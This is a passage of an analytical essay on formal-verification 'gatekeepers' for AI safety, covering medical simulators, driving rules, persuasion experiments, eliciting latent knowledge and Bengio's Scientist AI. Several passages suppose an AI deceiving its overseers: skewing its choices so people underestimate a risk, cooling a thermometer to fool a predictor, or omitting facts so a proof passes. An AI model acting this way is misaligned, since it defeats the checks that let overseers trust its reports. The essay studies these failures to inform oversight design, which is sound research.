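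In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials of such programs. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. Glucose moves between two compartments, one for the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other for tissues that exchange it more slowly. Insulin also has two compartments, the liver and the blood. Food passes through a two-part stomach into the gut. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove some when blood glucose is high.

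The model has 26 adjustable numbers, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The developers varied these to create 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated the errors of three commercial sensors and the characteristics of two pumps. In April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas based solely on tests in the simulator.

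*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes a control program that uses deep reinforcement learning, which makes its workings hard for people to read. The program's developers tested it on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from an open-source version of the simulator. The simulator contains no lungs or immune system, and it didn't need to model how the program chose doses because it only had to calculate their effects.

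Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. They call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials but "not a substitute" for them. The simulator is meant to expose bad programs cheaply before anyone tries them on a patient, and it can be useful for that even if it misses some dangers, whereas a gatekeeper would need it to miss none.

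Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that patients in later trials had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients in the simulator's first version did. That version was therefore unsound in the direction that matters most, since it made some dangerous doses look safe.

One cause was that the model left out a change in how insulin acts. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that insulin paradoxically acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level, which makes a low worse. The first version also lacked glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Unlike the first omission, this one would have made lows look worse than they are. The developers had also based the virtual patients on measurements of people without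 diabetes, because they had no reliable figures for people with it.

A new version in 2013 added both effects. Visentin and colleagues compared it with measurements from 24 patients after a total of 96 meals, and it reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia well. This supports the additions, but 24 people are too few to reveal rare dangers.

*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) points out that the repaired version still gave the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast and dinner. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. Kovatchev and colleagues knew this in 2009 but lacked the measurements to model it. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues added the daily variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (2018). The simulator also left out exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible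 insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022), though other researchers had built a separate simulator that includes it.

The developers' selection of virtual patients would also be a problem for a gatekeeper. In the 2013 version, they discarded roughly the most unusual 5% of candidates, along with any whose physiology looked implausible. This makes sense for building a realistic population, but a verifier has to consider the worst case, and the patient whom a dose would harm may well be an unusual one.

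### One hormone and any molecule

Despite these faults, the simulator has been useful for many years, mainly because the control program, however well it plans, can only choose the dose of one hormone. Doctors have known for a century what an overdose of that hormone does.

A rough calculation shows how much such a model can do. Doctors estimate how much one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by dividing 1,700 by the number of units the patient needs each day. If a patient's glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre and must not fall below 70, an extra dose may lower it by at most 50. The virtual adults of 2008 needed between 21.3 and 98.4 units a day, and 47.2 on average.

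| Virtual adult | Units needed per day | Fall in glucose per extra unit | Largest extra dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 21.3 | 80 | 0.62 units |
| Average | 47.2 | 36 | 1.38 units |
| Least sensitive | 98.4 | 17 | 2.89 units |

Without information about which of these adults the patient is, a gatekeeper can allow only 0.62 units, less than half of what the average one could take. Once someone enters the patient's daily requirement, the gatekeeper can allow the average adult 1.38 units. The rule of thumb is only an estimate, so a real gatekeeper would need a margin for error and for things like exercise, but the quantity that needs the margin is known.

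Nobody knows where in the body a new molecule will act. It might act on any of thousands of proteins in any organ, or break down into other chemicals that act somewhere else. Toxicologists have no upper limit on what it could do to a person that is comparable to the energy limit on the hospital's boiler.

Models exist for some of the ways a drug can be toxic. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2011 model for drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms pass in and out of heart cells. Researchers simulated the effects of 31 compounds on three kinds of channel and used the results to sort the compounds by risk. The risk of each compound was already known from patients.

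The researchers had to give the model laboratory measurements of how strongly each compound blocks each channel. The model could then calculate the effects of three known pathways on a heart cell, but it couldn't identify a fourth. A compound that destroyed the liver but didn't harm the heart would have passed. In this respect, the heart model is more like the diabetes simulator than the model Skalse described.

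Balmus and colleagues find that models of the heart and liver are fairly well developed, but models of some other organs are at an early stage. The most detailed simulations each take hours on high-performance computers. Even at one hour per molecule, checking a million molecules one after another would take 114 years. The simulated trials they review also leave out dosing errors, other medicines and whether patients take the drug as prescribed, any of which can determine whether a drug does harm.

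Predicting what happens inside even a single cell is hard. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when scientists alter one or two of its genes. None of the seven did better than deliberately simple methods, such as predicting the effect of altering two genes by adding the known effects of altering each one. Newer models may have overtaken these baselines, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large model trained on cells has learned how cells work.

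Regulators are nonetheless relying more on computer models. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from immune proteins, and for some other drugs. Computer models of toxicity are among the intended replacements. Balmus and colleagues describe a wider move toward requiring stronger evidence for a model when its use carries more risk.

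These plans require much less than the proof Skalse had in mind. A toxicity model only has to predict harm to people better than tests on mice, which often predict it poorly, and careful human trials still follow. A gatekeeper that released a chemical based only on its model would have no such trials to reveal its mistakes.

### Ruling out infection without simulating a body

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a critique of formal verification for AI safety, made a similar objection about viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that a gatekeeper could check genetic sequences before a machine manufactures them. Dickson replied that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people requires accurately simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and he noted that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes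 in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Ammann answered that Dickson was asking for precision when a guarantee needs only soundness. Predicting how often a particular patient will cough might take a simulation of the whole body. But a virus can't infect anyone without entering a cell, so people can rule out infection by showing that none of its proteins would let it into a human cell. To show that, they need to model only a tiny patch of the cell's surface.

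In her argument, H is the set of sequences that could infect people, and E is the larger set of sequences that could get into human cells. Everything in H is also in E, so a sequence outside E could not infect people. The gatekeeper passes a sequence only if it can show that the sequence is outside E. It therefore doesn't have to work out which members of E are dangerous, the task that seemed to require a simulated body.

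However, the gatekeeper also rejects every harmless member of E. Ammann acknowledges that these include some helpful gene therapies, which carry genes into a patient's cells. Suppose researchers request 1,000 safe and useful sequences, and 100 are for gene therapies in E. The gatekeeper could pass at most 90% of the sequences, and the 100 it rejected might be the most valuable.

To recover some of that value, Ammann suggests a second stage, in which scientists would look for an antibody that neutralises each suspicious protein and store the antibody's recipe. They would refuse to manufacture a sequence only if they couldn't find an antibody for it. Like the backup that turns off the hospital's burner, a reliable remedy makes it safe to allow things whose effects nobody can fully predict. She concedes that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

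Her reply refutes Dickson's claim that a guarantee would require a simulated body. However, somebody still has to predict reliably what can get into a cell, even for proteins that nobody has seen before, and this is difficult. The guarantee also covers only infection. As Dickson points out, a genetic sequence can do harm in other ways. Each of these would need its own argument about a step that is necessary for the harm.

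Dickson also criticised Omohundro's plan with Tegmark. Omohundro said he had never meant a machine to judge which sequences are safe. He would have a board of biosafety experts draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would check requests against it. This check requires no model of the body. But the experts would have to predict each sequence's effects themselves, and nobody could make a new sequence until they had done so.

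### How far to stay behind another car

People's behaviour is harder to model than their bodies in most respects, but a physical limit sometimes compensates for this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people's behaviour as nondeterministic rather than build an accurate and readable model of people, which would itself be a general AI.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the company Mobileye published in 2017, works much like this. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the driver ahead may brake at any moment, as hard as b′. The self-driving car takes a time r to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If v is its own speed and v′ the speed of the car in front, the minimum distance is

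d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)² ÷ 2b − v′² ÷ 2b′.

The first two terms are the distance the self-driving car covers before it responds, the third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The self-driving car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The self-driving car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² ÷ (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop, while the car in front needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

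This calculation is the same whether the driver ahead is drunk, angry or avoiding an animal. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Test results from before the change might then no longer apply, but the 40.4 metres would still be enough as long as no car's brakes improved.

A gap of about two seconds is only a small drawback on an open road, but in heavy traffic other drivers will keep moving into it. The manufacturer can shorten the gap without learning anything about drivers. If the self-driving car could also reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of only 12.8 metres.

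But the limit of 8 is an assumption and can be wrong. If the car in front has very good tyres, it might brake at 10, which raises the minimum distance to 45.4 metres. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the self-driving car needs the full 65.4 metres.

The rules also leave out some things that drivers do. An oncoming driver can swerve across the road at any moment, and a model that allowed for this would never permit the car to drive. Seshia and colleagues foresaw this problem for overapproximate models of traffic. Mobileye's rules avoid it by assuming that other drivers stay within certain reasonable limits, and are meant to ensure only that the self-driving car won't cause an accident. That is valuable, but weaker than ensuring that nobody gets hurt.

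### When the AI can talk to people

The distance rule works because a large enough gap makes any braking by the driver ahead harmless. A message is different because the reader's possible actions include the harm itself. Suppose the hospital's AI writes to a nurse, and the world model allows for anything a person could do after reading the message, including giving a patient a fatal dose. A verifier that assumes the worst would have to block the message, even if it were only a greeting.

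To approve any messages at all, the model has to rule out some of the reader's possible responses, and that requires psychology. The commenter who questioned how much valuable work could meet Ammann's condition of a single right answer also noted that she recommends the method for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. The commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or even write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

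Ammann largely concedes the point in her post. She doesn't think the method is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally seems intractable. Dickson's discussion of misinformation shows why. Somebody might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the builders of the world model wouldn't know whose mind to model. And an authentic photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so checking that every statement is true wouldn't be enough.

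Ammann would instead use the method where individual choices average out, as in an electricity grid. If each of 10,000 households has an even chance of boiling a kettle in a given hour, independently of the others, the probability that between 4,800 and 5,200 do so is above 99.99%. This calculation requires no psychology beyond the even chance, but it does require the households to decide independently. A football match on television can lead thousands of people to boil kettles at half-time, and so could an AI able to message them all at once.

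Experiments on persuasion give some idea of what a model of readers would have to cover. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change volunteers' opinions in written conversations. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the effects of the AI and human persuaders with the effect of a chat unrelated to politics.

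| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

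If expert persuaders can't match the AI even after studying its methods, human reviewers may not be able to predict the effect of its next message. They may therefore be a poor substitute for a model of psychology.

In the same study, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This result helps the defenders because a gatekeeper can limit length and speed without any model of the reader, much as it can fix the times at which an AI sends its answers.

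The limit made the AI less persuasive, but it was still about as persuasive as a coached debater. This result is also an average. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a position and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable. Someone who is ill, lonely or easily led might respond far more strongly than either group, and a safety guarantee would have to cover that person too. The figures also don't show whether the influence was harmful or ordinary. Persuading someone to give money to a children's charity is usually good, and a gatekeeper that blocked everything persuasive would also block sound advice.

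Another way to limit influence is to restrict the words a system can use, as Dalrymple proposed for solar-panel robots that talk to people only through a structured script. If a robot has only 50 sentences, people can examine each one in advance. They can't examine every conversation, because there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of just ten sentences. Each sentence therefore has to be harmless wherever it occurs. "Please stand back from the ladder" probably meets that condition, but "Yes, that's safe" doesn't, because whether it is harmless depends on what the person has just asked.

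## Where a sufficiently predictive model could come from

A robot that speaks only fifty approved sentences needs little psychology in its world model, but it can't answer questions nobody foresaw. Many people will want an AI that talks freely, invents drugs or designs whole factories. If such an AI's safety specification covers everything that could go wrong, the gatekeeper's model may have to predict the world nearly as well as the AI does. People could try to write that model as code, extract it from the AI under review, or train a separate predictor with no goals of its own.

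### Turning existing science into code

Dalrymple's original plan depends on the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, the idea that existing science is good enough for people to build a simulation in which a proof of safe behaviour carries over to the real world. The simulation must also run efficiently enough for an AI to train in it. Where scientists are unsure, it would include enough theories that at least one comes close to the truth, so its builders wouldn't have to settle every scientific question.

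Under the plan supporters described in 2023, AI systems would read about two million scientific papers and turn the useful findings into code. People would then check the code line by line, and each change would be small enough for one expert to understand completely.

People may be able to review the whole simulation. If it has 100 million lines and a reviewer can check 1,000 a day, a team of a hundred would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. That is a large project, but much smaller than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost billions. The critic doubted that there would be a simulation good enough to review. He found it very implausible that building one would be as easy as building the collider. Another commenter expected it to take about sixty years instead of six.

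The plan treats quantum chemistry, the study of how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, as the lowest level the simulation needs. In the most detailed objection, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulations replied that chemists can't even reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, which carries current without resistance. Simulating quantum effects on the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ such cubes. The commenter worried that an AI might design a tiny machine that depends on weak forces between molecules, which the usual approximations get wrong.

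This objection doesn't matter for the hospital's boiler, because an energy limit replaces the detailed simulation, but nobody knows a comparable limit for new materials and drugs. The simulation could allow for every outcome that chemists can't rule out, but the gatekeeper would then block many inventions people wanted from the AI.

One reply was that a specialised AI could handle the chemistry, much as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from shapes that biologists had measured, so it doesn't have to simulate the motion of every atom. A similar shortcut might make the simulation far more predictive, but part of the simulation would then be a neural network that nobody could check line by line.

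An AI might be able to exploit such effects even if nobody can simulate them, contrary to another reply, because inventors often find things that work before anyone can explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane discovered how it relieves pain only in 1971. An AI might likewise find a useful molecule by recognising a pattern, without a theory that a gatekeeper could use to bound the molecule's side effects.

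Existing science will also fall behind an AI that makes discoveries of its own. People could require the AI to submit evidence for each discovery, then repeat the experiments themselves and add the confirmed results to the simulation. The simulation would then improve only as fast as laboratories could confirm discoveries, and the gatekeeper would have to hold back any plan that depended on an unconfirmed result.

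One commenter proposed accepting a less precise simulation and testing the AI in many different simulated worlds, which he thought could give about 80% confidence that it is safe. That might be a worthwhile safeguard, but it replaces the proof with the kind of testing the gatekeeper was supposed to improve on.

### World models for games

The critic wanted early prototypes, partly because he expected them to fail. One person who had explained the plan to outsiders later said his main concern was the lack of prototypes. He had hoped for a demonstration in a game such as *Super Mario*. Other researchers have since used AI systems to write world models for simple games, which gives some evidence of what the method can achieve.

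WorldCoder, a 2024 system, writes a single Python program that describes how a game responds to the player's actions. According to *PoE-World* (2025), such programs need less data than neural networks but don't scale well beyond gridworlds, which are simple games on a board of squares. They scale poorly because the system has to search for one large program that explains everything.

*PoE-World* instead combines many small programs, each of which describes part of the game. Its method, a *product of experts*, multiplies the probabilities from the separate programs and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one program describes the effect of the hospital's burner on the water and another describes the effect of the showers:

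| | Water gets cooler | Stays the same | Gets warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burner program | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Shower program | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Rescaled | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

With this method, a brief demonstration was enough to produce models that support planning in complicated Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps. The models can also represent chance and information hidden from the player.

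This is a clear advance on WorldCoder, but its main advantage over neural networks is that it can learn from little data. The result doesn't show that programs would predict better than a neural network with plenty of data, and neural world models already cover much richer settings, such as the three-dimensional game *Minecraft*. Atari games also suit programs because each game is itself a few kilobytes of code, so a short program that predicts it perfectly must exist. There is no reason to think a short program could perfectly predict what happens to the patients on a hospital ward.

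Small programs are easier to read than one large program, but a reader who approves each one separately can still miss a fault in the combination. If the programs are combined by simply multiplying their probabilities, any outcome that one program gives a probability of zero also gets zero in the combined model. A single program that wrongly ruled out a burner jam would therefore make the whole model unsound.

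In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes writing world models as programs and verifying them while an agent is working. Suppose a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. A language model would revise the robot's task and write a new program describing the warehouse. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to correct it. The robot would then act, collect new observations and start the cycle again.

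The proposal also deals with overconfidence. A robot might find a shortcut that looks safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the world model to include a measure of its own reliability in each area, so that the verifier can refuse to certify the shortcut.

This is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange names several obstacles. The programs may be inconsistent, verification may be too slow to repeat so often, and small errors in the model or specification may grow from one cycle to the next. The verifier also can't show that the program describes the actual warehouse, only that it satisfies the specification. If the same language model writes both, it could make a proof easier by leaving out the forklifts, and only observations of the warehouse would reveal the omission.

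### What ARIA's programme has changed

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA was the best-funded attempt to make this approach work. It had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning AI systems to use its modelling tools, but ARIA cancelled that part and moved the money to the tools themselves. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so broadening the tools would achieve more than developing specialised AI systems to use them. Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years (ARIA, 2026).

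In May 2026, Ammann wrote the second version of Dalrymple's thesis, which also drops the goal of an early international agreement to use gatekeepers. Ammann's version focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By then, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The thesis still sets out ambitious plans for world models. It proposes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and nondeterminism. It also proposes a database in which many AI agents could build and check models at once. It doesn't report a finished gatekeeper or a world model of a real hospital, economy or ecosystem. The verified systems it cites as precedents, such as seL4, are older than the programme.

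The thesis's plans for scientific models are also more modest than the sufficiency hypothesis. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, it suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. That would catch contradictions between the parts of a large model but not omissions, since a model of the boiler that leaves out the jam can still be consistent.

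Starting with software makes sense, but success there would be little evidence for the sufficiency hypothesis, which is about the parts of the world that have no program text to start from.

### The diamond in the vault

A gatekeeper that could use the knowledge of the AI under review would, from the start, match that AI's ability to predict the world. The difficulty is getting the AI to reveal that knowledge truthfully, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. They usually explain it with an example that Paul Christiano and his colleagues published in 2021.

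An AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the locks and alarms. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan the AI might carry out. To predict the picture accurately, the network may also have to predict what will happen in the vault, including whether a thief will put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. People see only the predicted picture, but want to ask the network whether the diamond will still be there.

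They could train an additional network, called a reporter, to answer that question from the first network's internal workings. But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Reporter that tracks the diamond | Reporter that imitates a human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
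| It stays in the vault | The diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Something that looks like the diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

If the training cases come only from the first two rows, the developers can't tell from them which reporter they have. The reporters differ in the third row, where the developers most need the truth.

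The critic thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting a model that predicts the important variables as well as the AI does and lets people read them off. With such a model, people could usually judge harm for themselves, without a formal definition of it. He would therefore count the model as a solution to ELK, not a way around it.

Skalse agreed that people would probably have to solve ELK, or learn to interpret neural networks, if they first trained a network to predict raw sensor data and then tried to extract the variables from it. He wasn't optimistic about that. He suggested instead training a network to directly predict the variables in the definition of harm. Nobody could read its workings, but people could easily see from its output whether it predicted harm.

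The critic replied that this depends on how the network behaves in cases that people can't label. Developers can always train a network to predict whether the diamond is in the vault in cases where they can check. In the hospital, a network trained on thermometer readings might learn to predict the readings instead of the water's temperature. If an AI cooled the sensor, the network could correctly predict a reading of 45 degrees while the water was at 60.

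Engineers could interfere with the thermometer in thousands of trials and measure the water's temperature with a second one, though this would test only the kinds of interference they had thought of. If the question were, for example, whether a piece of advice harmed its reader, they might have to wait years for the correct label, or never learn it.

The critic also said that if people had all the important variables and no single failure could be catastrophic, they could train the AI with human feedback on those variables instead. Skalse replied that he would rely on the network only in situations similar to its training, where statistical theory supports its predictions, and that he assumed the network itself wouldn't try to deceive anyone. Even then, he thought, a proof would give a stronger guarantee than human feedback, and he used his chess example to show why. This is a good reply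 because a proof can cover moves that no tester tried, but it works only if the network is also reliable on those moves. Nobody knows how to ensure that kind of reliability for a model of nearly everything.

### What an agent's choices reveal

A mathematical result suggests that a capable AI contains the knowledge a gatekeeper needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's behaviour determines an approximate world model, and gives a procedure for extracting it. Here, "world model" means a table of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

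The theorem applies to an agent that can pursue many different goals, including composite goals, which have several parts in sequence. The number of parts is the goal's *depth*. The agent may be imperfect, but its failure rate must stay below a fixed limit. The theorem also assumes that the environment's next state depends only on the present state and action. The proof requires the agent to be good at only a fairly small set of composite goals.

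An AI's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose people want to know how often a valve sticks when the AI opens it. They tell the AI to open the valve 100 times and let it choose between two goals: that the valve sticks more than k times, or that it sticks k times or fewer. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 29 and "k or fewer" when k is 30. The value of k at which it switches therefore reveals the probability. An imperfect agent might switch a little earlier or later.

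With one attempt, the choice reveals only whether the valve is more likely to stick than not. This helps explain why the theorem gives no useful limit on the error for goals of depth one. The paper separately concludes that the behaviour of *myopic* agents, which are reliable only at such goals, doesn't determine a useful model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate prediction is possible. The theorem strengthens this argument by showing that if the AI can carry out such plans for a wide range of goals, an accurate model is implicit in its behaviour. But an AI that reacts well from moment to moment may do damage without containing such a model.

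Extraction would be hard to use for safety, though, partly because rare events barely affect the agent's choices. If the valve sticks once in 10,000 attempts, a perfect agent will bet that it never sticks in any series shorter than about 6,900 attempts, just as it would if the valve could not stick at all. To detect the risk addressed by Dalrymple's sample specification with questions of this kind, people would need an agent that could plan reliably over thousands of steps.

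The extracted table would also contain only the states that people had listed. If they described the vault by its camera images, the table would predict images, and they still wouldn't know whether the diamond was there. A table for a system with just 20 switches would have to cover more than a million starting states for each action, so people couldn't read a table for a hospital even if they had one.

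Finally, the procedure relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals it receives. An AI that wanted people to underestimate a risk could choose as if the valve never stuck. It would then fail at some goals more often than the theorem allows, but people would discover this only by letting it pursue those goals many times. The theorem therefore shows that a cooperative agent's behaviour contains the knowledge, but not that people could extract it from an AI they don't trust.

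### A predictor without goals

Bengio's *Scientist AI* would remove the need to question an untrusted agent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he described a predictor that estimates whether statements are true but, like a weather model, has no stake in the answer. It could estimate the harm that another AI's action might cause, and a gatekeeper could use that estimate to decide whether to block the action.

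Bengio and other colleagues had published bounds on the probability of harm in 2024. They start from the fact that nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so a gatekeeper should consider the worst risk under any theory that remains plausible. A standard result about Bayesian updating says how far this has to go. If the true theory starts with probability w, then with probability at least 1 − d its probability never falls below d × w, however much data arrives. The true theory generates the data, so the data rarely count strongly against it. The true risk of an action is therefore, with the same confidence, no higher than

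the greatest risk under any theory whose current probability is at least d × w.

For example, if w and d are both 1%, the gatekeeper has to consider every theory with a probability of at least one in ten thousand. The theory that the hospital's burner jams after eight minutes has a probability of 1%, so it is included. If this theory predicts that a ten-minute run is certain to cause a scald, the limit on the risk is 100% and the gatekeeper blocks the run. This is stricter than averaging over the theories, which would give a risk of 1%.

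The result holds only if the true theory is on the list. People also don't know w, and if they assume that the true theory might have started with a probability of only one in a billion, the level drops to one in a hundred billion. Many far-fetched theories would exceed that level, and any one of them could block a useful action. Each theory also has to give a probability of harm, and the critic argued that finding out whether a theory predicts harm was the hard part of Bengio's plan, which averaging or comparing theories did little to solve.

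*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem. Language models learn mostly from text made up of people's claims, so they learn what people would say. The Scientist AI's training data would separate what someone claimed from whether it is true. If a nurse wrote that water at 43 degrees is free of bacteria, the data would record that the nurse wrote this, and the absence of bacteria would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain the evidence, and it must always include the possibility that the claim is true.

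People could then ask about the bacteria themselves instead of asking what a nurse would write. In the vault example, the aim is to get the reporter that tracks the diamond instead of the one that imitates a viewer. The Explainer's statements would also show, in ordinary language, some of the reasoning behind an estimate. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the network might represent things that its statements can't express.

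As a guardrail, the predictor would compare the probability of harm if an answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. It would convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.5, an answer that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.03% is withheld, because the log-odds rise by 1.1. An answer that raises the risk from 30% to 40% is released, because they rise by only 0.44. A gatekeeper would therefore probably need a limit on total risk as well. The comparison also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong in an emergency ward.

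### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training meant to produce honest estimates might still happen to produce a network that skews its answers to cause harm. The 2026 paper tries to bound the probability of this. Its main requirement is that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. Under this requirement, developers couldn't even choose between two saved versions of the network based on which led to better results in use.

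The argument compares networks with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any such group before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share in any group. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose training ends in one group with probability 70% and in another with probability 30%. The dangerous share was originally one in a trillion in the first group and five in a trillion in the second, and C is 1,000. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.3 × 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.2 in a billion. This is below C × R, which is 5 in a billion.

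The inequality is simple arithmetic, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. If a plan needed 20 false assurances, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of getting all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. They expect C to be small because training gives no signal favouring the dangerous networks. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured C or R for a real network, and Bengio and colleagues admit that their formal condition on training would be hard to test from outside.

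The 2026 argument focuses on coordinated mistakes, but a gatekeeper can fail through a single one. If the AI needs only one false assurance, such as a wrong answer about a zero-day, its chance of getting it in this example is one in ten. The argument also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing, as well as deliberate misuse by people. It measures danger against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, not against the truth. If the data contain no sign that the burner jams, a predictor can meet every condition and still approve the ten-minute run. The argument gives some reason to think that the predictor has no hidden agenda, but it doesn't establish that the check is sound.

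### When a prediction changes the world

A predictor can influence events even if its developers never ask it to act. If the hospital's predictor forecasts that hot water will run out this evening, patients who hear this may shower early and use it all up. If it forecasts plenty of hot water, they may spread out their showers so that the water lasts. Either forecast would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor should give.

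Bengio and colleagues analyse a small example in which a marker on a line moves one step left or right. The probability that it moves right equals the predictor's forecast, within the range from 25% to 75%. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of position 10 and 25% whenever it was right of it. Each forecast would be correct, but the marker would tend to drift to position 10.

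The paper's symmetry condition rules this out. Roughly, if the predictor pushes the marker right at position −5, it must push left equally hard at position 5, so it can't steer towards 10 from both places. The authors point out that it could still steer towards 0, the centre of the symmetry. When several forecasts would each come true, the authors want separate, inspectable code to choose between them by stated criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm.

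The critic doubted that the distinction between a predictor and an agent would matter much in practice. He argued that an AI has to direct its own thinking, much as people do, to reason well about the world. The Scientist AI does some of this, since the Explainer selects which statements to consider. Deciding what to think about next is very different from wanting to take over a hospital, but a system that became very good at it might be hard to distinguish from one with its own aims.

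Skalse thought a world model was unlikely to scheme unless its developers trained it on a task that involves acting, or trained it to model something that schemes, such as a human being. He accepted that guaranteeing this would require some further property. The second exception matters a lot here, because a model that predicts nearly everything has to predict people. Bengio answers that a system can predict a liar without lying, as a detective can. That is true of detectives, but developers would have to establish whether it is true of a given neural network.

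It also takes little effort to turn a good predictor into an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that one can use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the action with the best estimates. He sees this as an advantage, because people want agents and he hopes to extend the same guarantees to them. But whether the system has goals then depends partly on how people use the predictor. Someone who stole it could leave out the safety goal and choose actions using only their own.

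### What parity would leave for the verifier to do

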